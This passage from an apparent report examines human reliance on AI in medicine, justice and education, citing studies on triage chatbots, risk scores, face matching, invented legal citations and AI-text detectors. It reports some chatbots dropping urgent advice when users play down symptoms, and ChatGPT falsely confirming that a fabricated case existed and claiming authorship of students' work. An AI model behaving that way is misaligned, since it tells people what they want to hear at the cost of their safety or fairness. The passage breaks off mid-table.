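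The size of the effect is less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated and that 12 errors in 40 is a high rate, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice. The experiment also used different mammograms for the correct and incorrect suggestions. If the 12 with incorrect suggestions were harder to read, radiologists would have done worse on them even without AI, though that probably doesn't explain the whole 60-point difference.

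Later evidence on experts is mixed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, once with an AI's marks and once without. On scans where the AI's marks were false alarms, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

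With 30 readings per group, a modest effect on the experts could have gone unnoticed. The form of the advice may also matter. A mark on a scan shows the reader where to look, and an expert can recognise a harmless variation. A BI-RADS rating is a conclusion about the whole image, so it is harder to check.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for sonographers, describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even when the researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. It also reports that an AI assistant in pathology improved results overall but led readers to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

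Junior staff may also become more confident for poor reasons. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessment of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating itself, their reasons were fairly evenly spread, and one was that the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A supervisor who reads only the final rating would not notice a change in confidence.

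### Chatbots and symptom tools for the public

A health chatbot usually has only what the user types, whereas a radiologist can see the image. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by KFF, an American health research organisation, in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. If the AI gives them a wrong answer, they may never see a clinician about the problem.

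Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK scripts describing a medical problem (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, February 2026). Each person imagined having the problem, chose one of five actions from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

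The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when tested alone with the full script. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

The loss happened in two places. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, so roughly 26 points were lost because the models didn't get the information they needed or misread it. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were right, which is hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

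Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to suggest. One participant held back a symptom and later used it to test the model's suggestions.

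Participants also tended to underestimate how urgent their problem was, with or without a chatbot, and only about 43% chose the right action. The models were also unreliable, choosing the right action 56.3% of the time when working alone. Two people sent the model very similar messages describing symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a potentially fatal bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

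All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. That may not help much with naming conditions, because the 2024 models could already identify a relevant condition in nearly every case. To help more, newer models would have to get better at asking questions and making the important suggestion stand out. The participants were also acting from a script, whereas someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or be too frightened to type much.

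A chatbot sometimes needs to ask a question before giving advice. *CARE-Bench* argues that if a user types only "I feel dizzy", the best reply is a targeted question with a brief safety warning. A long answer that combines self-care, emergencies and follow-up questions leaves the user unsure what to do next. If the user then mentions weakness on one side, the chatbot should tell them to call for emergency help.

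Chatbots can also misjudge urgency even when they have the necessary facts. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for consumers, on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too slow for 52% of emergencies and too urgent for 65% of cases that could have waited. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that it recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but not diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or developing respiratory failure. Patients might well recognise a stroke without help, so the chatbot failed in some of the cases where they most needed its advice.

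The way people describe symptoms can lead a chatbot to give wrong advice. When a case played down the symptoms, the odds that ChatGPT Health would shift towards less urgent advice rose almost twelvefold. *SIM-UT* (2026) found the same weakness in triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a medical model. When simulated users said things like "it's basically stopped" without giving any new clinical information, the chatbots withdrew their earlier advice and ended the conversation. Users are likely to find such a reply helpful, so satisfaction scores won't reveal the problem. The simulated users were language models, and Bean and colleagues found that simulated users were poor predictors of real people's results. Still, patients often play down symptoms, and the two tests had similar results.

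Some results are more encouraging. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave each chatbot all the clinical details in a single message. The chatbots recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in only 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%). They were often too cautious with milder cases. This test used different cases from the one on ChatGPT Health, so the two error rates aren't directly comparable. It also didn't test what happens when users leave out details, as many of Bean and colleagues' participants did.

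A decision-support tool for physicians also did better. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that its triage errors leaned towards caution. If these results are typical, people who are less able to spot a tool's mistakes are being offered the less cautious product.

Evidence of what happens to actual patients is scarce. Bean and colleagues note that many people now report having diagnosed themselves correctly with a chatbot, and cite a 2023 news story in which ChatGPT explained a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to. Such cases show that chatbots can help, but not how often, because people have less reason to tell a newspaper about a chatbot that suggested the wrong disease. The tests described here used written cases, so they show how often the advice was dangerous, but not how often following it harmed someone.

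### Where AI support helps less-trained health workers

Primary care physicians have fairly little experience with rare rashes, and the AI in the study by Xu and colleagues roughly tripled how often they put the right diagnosis first. Where there are few dermatologists, that could get many patients the right treatment sooner. The physicians' low starting accuracy makes their resistance to the AI's errors hard to judge, but it is also a reason to expect a benefit. Physicians who would seldom have known the right diagnosis lose few right answers by following a tool that is often right.

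The benefit depends on the tool's accuracy in real use, and the study made its tool look more accurate than it was. The researchers chose photos so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time. On the full set of test images, it correctly identified an average of only 48% of cases across the four main diseases. If the physicians gained the same amount from each right prediction and lost nothing from the wrong ones, a tool with 48% accuracy would have added about 13 points to their score, instead of the study's 21.5.

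An inaccurate tool can also harm some patients more than others. Without the AI, physicians in the study were 4.5 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. With it, the gap was 2.7 points, though that improvement could be chance. Xu and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which an AI with 84% accuracy also narrowed the gap but one with 47% accuracy widened it.

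Health services often hope that AI will let less-trained workers take over jobs from specialists (task-shifting). *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans done at the bedside or in a local clinic. Only two showed users any explanation of the AI's output, and none tested whether users understood the explanation or whether it changed their decisions. The guidelines for sonographers report that no experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan. Health services can therefore find out how accurate such a tool is, but they can seldom find out how a less-trained worker, such as a nurse in a village clinic, will respond when it is wrong.

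Unlike a hospital radiologist, that nurse may be a day's journey from the nearest specialist. Her realistic alternative to the tool is then her own judgement, and a tool that sometimes misleads her may still be much better than no tool. The same tool could do harm in a city hospital if it replaced a second opinion that patients already receive.

### What a clinic should establish first

A clinic that wants to give a tool to patients or junior staff can settle most of the important questions with a small trial.

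1. Is the tool accurate enough on the clinic's own patients? *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns that many factors can change a tool's performance in practice. The clinic can work out its own break-even accuracy by dividing the loss on wrong advice by the sum of the gain and the loss. If nurses gain 10 points when the tool is right and lose 30 when it is wrong, the tool has to be right more than 75% of the time. If missed disease is much worse than a false alarm, the clinic should do the sum separately for sick and healthy patients.

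2. Do junior staff catch its errors? A test like the one for the nurses in the last section will show this, provided that it records which diagnosis each person chose and not only whether it was right.

3. What will patients actually type? The trial should use real people describing their own complaints, including people who leave things out or say that it's probably nothing. Tests with complete written cases or simulated patients are useful for finding faults early, but they can't replace this step.

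4. How often does the tool miss an emergency, and how often does it send someone in needlessly? *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) lists both among the risks that a clinic can measure, along with poor information gathering, overreliance and unclear points of clinician oversight. It also cautions against treating every disagreement with a hospital's triage record as an error, because the triage nurse could see the patient and check vital signs.

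5. Who is missing from the trial? In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 of 114 patients completed a conversation with AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot. That is a good completion rate, but the participants tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60. Just over half of the participants were extremely confident about filling in medical forms on their own. A clinic with many older patients, or many who speak another language at home, would need to recruit them deliberately.

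6. At what point does a clinician see the case? Patients whom the tool reassures may never reach one, so the clinic should phone a sample of them a few days later and ask how they are.

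## Justice: judges, police and people without a lawyer

Courts can rarely check a tool's prediction the way a biopsy can check an app's assessment of a mole, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if the judge had released him. This makes it hard to tell whether judges rely on their tools too much or too little. The evidence, nearly all American, suggests that judges often ignore useful advice, while some police officers have treated a computer's suggestion as proof.

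### How a pretrial risk score works

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what terms. Many courts give the judge a pretrial risk assessment, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or face another arrest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), works in Dane County, Wisconsin.

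1. The inputs are nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal history. Race and gender are not among them.
2. A formula turns these facts into three scores: one with six levels for missing court, another with six levels for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime.
3. A second formula combines the scores with other information, such as the county's resources, and recommends either cash bail, for which the defendant has to deposit money, or release on a signature.

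The third step contains a policy choice as well as a prediction. Two counties could turn the same scores into different recommendations, so a judge who reads a "cash bail" recommendation as a forecast of crime misinterprets it.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges, finds that most risk-scoring tools use old statistical methods and hardly any use machine learning. The tools predict only moderately well. Studies of six pretrial tools found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, which means that a defendant who later got into trouble had a higher score than one who didn't about two-thirds of the time.

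The same risk category can mean different odds for different events. COMPAS, a commercial tool, rates defendants from 1 to 10 and groups the ratings into low, medium and high. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica checked what had happened to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Of those COMPAS rated medium or high risk for reoffending, 61% were arrested again within two years, sometimes for something as minor as driving with an expired licence. Of those it rated medium or high risk for violence, only 20% were later arrested for a violent crime. Going by arrests, a judge who detained everyone in the second group to prevent violence would have been wrong about four in five of them.

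### Whether judges follow the score

Judges vary widely in how often they follow these tools' recommendations. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, found that 15% of judges followed fewer than 40% of recommendations to release, while 22% followed more than 70%. Half of this variation was unrelated to any characteristic of the judge that the researchers could observe.

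The judges who followed the advice most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, yet the defendants assigned to these more lenient judges were no more likely to reoffend. If the two groups of judges saw similar defendants, those who followed the advice least were detaining many people for no gain in safety, which is underreliance by this report's definitions.

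Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied what happens when judges in a large mid-Atlantic city override a risk-scoring tool. Judges who release more defendants will see more missed court dates and new arrests, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked whether the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have had fewer missed court dates and new arrests than the 80 the judge chose.

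When judges overrode the algorithm, the rate of missed court dates and new arrests rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the number of judges in this research at 62, so the successful group is only about six people, and any explanation of their success is tentative.

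The successful judges had about as much experience as the other judges and similar politics, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the information in the score in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. The other judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the successful judges put more on mental health, drug use and money. A court that wants to know which judges' overrides help will have to check the results of those overrides.

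Other studies suggest that judges use scores selectively. Anwar and colleagues found that judges who departed from the advice often did so because they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool did. Since the score usually includes criminal history already, some judges may be counting it twice without knowing it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on sentencing in Virginia in which departures from the tool's advice tended to mean longer sentences for black defendants. Judges who follow scores selectively can therefore bring back the inconsistency that the court adopted the tool to reduce.

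### The trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of such a tool in real hearings. They randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation. The judge went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, so the judge would have made most of the matching decisions without it.

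The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following them automatically would have made the decisions worse, mainly because the PSA recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. So the overrides in Dane County seem to have done some good, whereas most of those that Angelova and colleagues studied did harm. A 30% override rate is not by itself evidence of a problem, and a county that pressed its judges to follow the tool because of research from another city might jail more people unnecessarily.

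From this and other evidence, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That seems right for the trial above. But they also cite a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies, in which the odds of incarceration with a tool were 0.63 times the odds without it. They call this reduction small, but it is larger than they suggest. If half of defendants were jailed without a tool, about 39% would be jailed with one. The better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

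The review also finds no sign that judges rely on the tools too much, and notes that the influence of Virginia's tool shrank over time. But frequent overrides don't rule out overreliance, because a judge could reject a third of all recommendations and still accept most of the wrong ones.

### Missing outcomes and flawed measures

Researchers can't see what a detained person would have done if released. If they assume that he would have behaved like a released person with the same score, they can mistake a sensible decision for an error. For example, the judge may have detained him because he threatened a witness in the courtroom, which the score doesn't include.

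Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the more or less random assignment of defendants to judges. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would have detained, and how those people behave after release helps to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. The method still requires extrapolation for defendants whom hardly any judge releases, although several ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

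The trial needed less guesswork, because it could show whether the tool reduced the judge's mistakes without counting them all. Suppose 1,000 arrestees are randomly assigned to each of two groups, and about the same number in each, *N*, would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. *N* is unknown. Without the tool, the judge releases 700, of whom 560 stay out of trouble. With it, she releases 720, of whom 575 do. Unnecessary cash bail falls from *N* − 560 cases to *N* − 575, a drop of 15 whatever *N* is, while releases that end in trouble rise from 140 to 145. On balance, the tool has prevented ten mistakes. In the real trial the difference was close to zero.

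Re-arrest is also a flawed proxy for crime, especially because arrests depend partly on where officers patrol. This may favour the algorithm over judges, because its designers built it to predict arrests and the researchers then score it on arrests. A judge who correctly saw that a man was harmless but lived on a heavily policed street would be marked wrong if the man were re-arrested. This objection applies less to Angelova and colleagues, who found much the same when they counted only missed court dates, which courts record themselves. However, a person can miss a court date without being dangerous to anyone.

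### How a list of faces becomes an arrest

A facial recognition search starts with a photo of an unknown person, often from a security camera. Software turns the face into a string of numbers, compares it with the strings for faces in a database, and lists the most similar ones. A list of 20 people includes at least 19 who aren't the person in the photo, or 20 if that person isn't in the database. One Florida system held over 38.5 million images in 2022, so it could probably find a lookalike for almost anybody.

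Robert Dillon's case shows how one person named on such a list can become a suspect. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against police use of the technology, set out his side in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which contains allegations rather than findings.

1. A man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A police officer took photos of a screen that was showing the security footage. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.
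2. A sergeant at another agency ran a search and reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The sergeant didn't mention any other candidates or the poor quality of the photo.
3. The investigator phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The investigator replied that he was convinced it was him.
4. Another officer showed six photos to the restaurant's manager. She had been busy during the incident, but knew the man as a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure.
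5. The warrant application presented the match and the manager's choice as if they supported each other. It left out the phone call. It also left out that the suspect was a regular, that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, and that a search of licence-plate cameras had found no trace of his vehicles in the county.

A judge signed the warrant, and Dillon spent a night in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charge. The 93% measured how similar two sets of numbers were, not the chance that Dillon was the man, but neither the investigator nor the judge could tell that from the wording.

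The manager's choice added much less evidence than it seemed to. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from six photos 60% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect whom police found by ordinary means 10% of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises a 50% probability of guilt to 86%. But a face search turns up an innocent suspect because he looks like the culprit, and the other five people are in the line-up because they look like the suspect. If a witness would pick this innocent suspect 50% of the time, the same pick raises the probability of guilt only from 50% to 55%.

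### What the wrongful arrests have in common

*More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, written by Yu and Wessler for the ACLU, lists 14 people who were wrongfully arrested, including Dillon. In at least seven cases, police ran a face search and a witness then picked the wrong person from a line-up. In others, the only confirmation was an officer's judgment that the two photos looked alike. Police usually had, or could easily have got, some evidence against the match.

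| Person arrested | What should have raised doubts |
|---|---|
| Michael Oliver | His arms were covered in tattoos, unlike the suspect's |
| Porcha Woodruff | She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect was not visibly so |
| Trevis Williams | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Nijeer Parks | DNA and fingerprint results were still on their way, and would have pointed to someone else |
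| Kimberlee Williams | She lived in Oklahoma, and the crimes took place in Maryland |

Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail, and her case shows how a warning can be lost as a search result is passed along. A bank's investigator emailed a picture of a fraudster to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. The bank told police in one county that facial recognition software had identified her, but not who had done the search or how. It told police in two other counties only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in the first county. Detectives in those two counties could not tell that software had been involved.

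Officers also overstate results among themselves. A *Washington Post* investigation from January 2025, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, found a police report that called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". In Reno, Nevada, an officer testified that his department customarily accepted face matches from reputable businesses as identification, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. He has since had training and says he would not do the same again.

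Nobody knows how many such arrests there have been. In June 2026, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counted 15. In March, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* had counted at least nine. The ACLU's named cases don't include Jason Vernau, a Miami man in the *Post*'s investigation, or Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit in Kentucky reached a ruling in November. Adding these two men brings the ACLU's count to 17. In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported on another man from the Jacksonville area.

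These are only the cases in which someone proved the mistake and also found out about the search. There is also no public total of the searches that led police to the right person, so the list shows how identifications go wrong but not how often. Most of the people on it are black, and Yu and Wessler cite studies in which the software made more false matches for people of colour, women, the young and the old.

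### Rulings and rules on face matches

Osorio's case produced the clearest ruling so far. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, had allegedly relied on a face match alone to identify Osorio as a cheque fraudster. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, for now, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such lawsuits. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only lets the case continue.

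According to the two lawsuits, the police departments in Florence and Jacksonville Beach already had a policy that a face match was only a lead. Jacksonville Beach's policy didn't specify what an officer had to do next, and an officer who believes he has the right suspect will probably feel he has followed up the lead once a witness agrees. Detroit and Indiana don't allow an arrest based only on a face match and a photo line-up. More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition altogether. New Jersey legislators are considering limits on the use of matches in arrest warrants.

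### Invented cases in court filings

Chatbots pose a different problem in court, because they may answer a request for legal precedents with a convincing list of cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited such cases. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had answered that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

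Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that dealt with material invented by AI. It had more than 500 entries before the end of 2025, and more than half involved people representing themselves. Nobody knows how many filings by lawyers or by self-represented people involve a chatbot, so these figures don't prove that either group is more careless. The database also leaves out inventions that no one noticed.

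Lawyers who file cases invented by an AI tool are new to the tool, but they also failed to use their legal knowledge. They could have checked a legal database in a minute or two to see whether each case existed. People without a lawyer may not know that such databases exist. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a British tax tribunal found that nine cases cited by a woman representing herself were fictitious. It accepted that she hadn't known this or how to check. She would have found it much harder to judge whether a real case supported her argument than to check that it existed.

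Courts have mostly been stricter with lawyers, who have professional duties and can face fines or referral to their regulator. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned that they could also face contempt proceedings. In one case before it, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

Courts sometimes punish lay people too. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeal court found that only two of the 24 cases in a self-represented man's brief were genuine, and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's costs, twice what the New York lawyers paid. Such a penalty may deter other people from filing whatever a chatbot gives them, but it doesn't help a person who can't afford a lawyer and doesn't know where to look up a case. A court could help more by putting a link to a free case-law database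 on its filing form, with an instruction to open every case before citing it.

### What to require before acting on an output

Before a judge uses a risk score, the court should be able to tell her what share of local defendants in each risk category missed court, and what share were rearrested, over a stated period. It should also give her a list of the score's inputs, so that she doesn't count a defendant's criminal record twice. The court should ask judges for a short reason each time they override the tool, and later show each judge whether the defendants she released missed court or were rearrested. These results will leave out the people she detained, but most judges currently get no such feedback. If the tool often recommends bail for people who cause no trouble when judges release them, as seems to have happened in Dane County, the court should change the formula behind the recommendations.

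Police need more than accurate software. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet allows only algorithms that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has evaluated. It also requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, and each department fills in the percentage. These conditions are sensible but would not have helped Dillon much, because even an excellent algorithm can return a lookalike when it gets a bad photo of a screen. The policy's requirement to keep records of every search would have been more useful to him.

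A police force should also require the following before anyone asks for a warrant:

- The officer who runs the search sends the investigator the original image, the whole list of candidates and their scores, with a statement that a score is not a probability of guilt.
- The investigator looks for evidence that would rule the person out, starting with where he was at the time and whether his height, build, scars and tattoos fit.
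- At least one piece of evidence links him to the crime without depending on his face, such as a fingerprint, a payment or a phone location. Neither a line-up nor an officer's own comparison of the photos counts.
- The application tells the judge that the suspect came from a face search, how good the image was, and what the investigator found that points away from him.

The judge who receives the application can enforce the last two conditions without a new law by asking what evidence would remain if the face match were excluded.

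## Education: teachers, schools and students

A teacher with a flagged essay is in much the same position as a detective with a face match, because both have a suspect and a software-generated score that is easy to misread. A plagiarism checker shows the passage that a student copied, but an AI-text detector has no original to show, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, so the teacher can't check its result by comparing two texts.

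### What a detector's percentage means

Turnitin, best known for its plagiarism checker, also gives lecturers a percentage for AI writing. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* (2024) defines this as the share of "qualifying text" that probably came from a language model. Only long-form prose qualifies, so the figure may not describe the whole document, as Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the classic report view* explains. If a 2,000-word lab report contains 500 words of continuous prose and the rest is tables and lists, a score of 40% means that the software attributes 200 words to AI, or a tenth of the report.

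Many people would read a Turnitin AI score of 40% as a 40% chance that the student cheated. UW-Superior's *Canvas*, a help page for lecturers at a Wisconsin university, encourages this reading by telling them that a higher score makes AI use more likely. This is partly true, because Turnitin finds more false positives among scores of 1% to 20% and marks those scores with an asterisk. But an honest student whose style resembles a chatbot's throughout could score 90%, while a student who pasted two chatbot-written paragraphs into a long essay would score far less.

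Turnitin's error rate is also easy to misread. In 2023 the company put its false-positive rate at under 1% for documents that score above 20%, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). That rate is the share of honest essays that the software flags, so a teacher can't treat it as the chance that a flagged essay is honest.

Suppose a college checks 300 essays, 30 of them written by AI, with a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of those written by students. It flags 24 of the AI-written essays and misses six. It also flags about five of the 270 student-written essays, so about one in six of the 29 flagged essays is a student's own work. If AI had written only three of the 300, about six of the eight flagged essays would be students' own work.

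As with repeated health alerts, the risk of a false flag grows with each essay checked. The errors probably fall repeatedly on the same students, because a student's style changes little from one essay to the next. A lecturer who runs a suspected student's older essays through the same detector and gets more flags may take them as confirmation, but the detector could simply be reacting to the same style.

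### How often detectors are wrong

The best commercial AI-text detectors now rarely flag prose that a person wrote without help. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran two of them on about 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, each with at least five essays. Nearly all the essays from before ChatGPT's release must have been written by people, so any flag on them was an error. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of the pre-ChatGPT applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%.

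Those figures count only essays that the detectors labelled as AI-written and, for GPTZero, only those labelled with high confidence. Both detectors can also label an essay "mixed". When the researchers also counted GPTZero's mixed and less confident labels, its false positives per essay rose about tenfold. The low error rates therefore apply to a school only if it counts the same labels as the researchers did.

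The text a school uploads can also affect an AI detector's verdict. Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and leftover formatting from the files before their final analysis. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, including 865 that changed from AI to not AI. A teacher who submits an essay with the assignment question still at the top could get a wrong verdict for the same reason.

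Free detectors are much less predictable. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. Binoculars wrongly flagged almost none of them as AI-written, RADAR flagged 88%, and a third detector flagged all of them. The researchers used each detector's default settings. A stricter threshold would presumably have reduced the false flags from some of the worst detectors, but a teacher who finds a detector online is likely to use the default settings too.

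Even an accurate AI detector can't show a teacher how much of the work is the student's. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts. Neither flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. The researchers then had a language model improve the prose of each abstract. The detectors flagged 38% to 80% of these edited versions, depending on the detector and the period, although humans had supplied all the ideas.

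Karr and colleagues treat this as a proxy for honest AI editing, but their instructions asked the model to rewrite the text, not just correct its grammar. Those flags would be correct at a school that bans AI rewriting, but they would be false accusations at one that allows help with language. A school therefore can't say how accurate its detector is until it has decided what it allows.

The problem remains without a detector, because teachers will still have suspicions. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. The officers' AUC was 0.70, well above chance but far below what commercial detectors achieve. About a third of the essays they suspected were human-written according to GPTZero. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the essay's quality and whether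 GPTZero had flagged it. An honest applicant whose writing sounds like a chatbot's can therefore get a lower mark without ever being accused of using AI.

### Which students get falsely flagged

The best-known finding about AI-writing detectors is that they are unfair to people writing in a second language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on essays from an English test for non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. Turnitin replied that its detector treated native and non-native writers differently only in texts under 300 words, below the minimum length it recommends.

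Newer evidence about commercial detectors is more reassuring. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. Park and colleagues' results look worse, with one detector flagging 88% of their manuscripts, but they had no native writers for comparison, so that detector might be just as bad for everybody. The old 61% figure isn't a good guide to current commercial detectors, but it is still a good reason to distrust an unknown free one.

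Park and colleagues show that style alone can change whether an AI detector flags a text. They compared manuscripts before and after a professional human editor revised them, so the author and content stayed the same. Editing cut false positives from 16.7% to 7.6% with a detector called MAGE but raised them from 25.2% to 31.6% with Fast-DetectGPT. A student who pays someone to polish her English might therefore become more or less likely to be flagged, depending on which detector her university uses.

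Autistic students may also be at risk, but so far the evidence that people and detectors mistake their writing for AI is mostly anecdotal. Differences between subjects are also hard to interpret. Pangram flagged 26.6% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025, compared with 2.1% of chemistry abstracts, and Karr and colleagues warn schools to expect higher rates outside the sciences. But Pangram had flagged no theology abstracts from a decade earlier, so theologians may simply have been using AI more.

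Some disputes have started with a basic misunderstanding of the tool. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' work into ChatGPT, asked whether ChatGPT had written it, and withheld grades based on the answers. ChatGPT has no record of what it has written for other people, and it often responds that it wrote text it didn't. At least one student cleared their name with time-stamped drafts.

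A false flag can harm students even when they are later cleared. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 allegations of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating them, and it has since stopped using Turnitin's AI detector. It took six months to clear one nursing student and withheld her results while she was applying for jobs.

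### Predicting which pupils will drop out

Early-warning systems give schools a risk score for each pupil so that staff can help before the pupil drops out. About half of American public schools had one by 2015. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough evaluation of such a system. It covers Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which ran from 2012 to 2023.

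Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) calculated a score for each pupil from more than 40 facts, including attendance, test scores, race and family income. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* defines the score as the likelihood, from 0 to 100, of finishing high school within four years. Despite its name, the system didn't predict dropping out, because it counted a pupil who needed a fifth year the same as one who left at 16.

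The software then turned the score into a label. The cut-off was 78.5, but the software allowed for a margin of error of about three points for most pupils, so a pupil scoring 75 was labelled "high risk" and one scoring 76 "moderate". The last column of this table is calculated from Perdomo and colleagues' rounded figures.

| Label | Share of pupils | Graduated on time | Did not graduate on time, per 1,000 pupils |
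|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | about 70% | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% | 10 |
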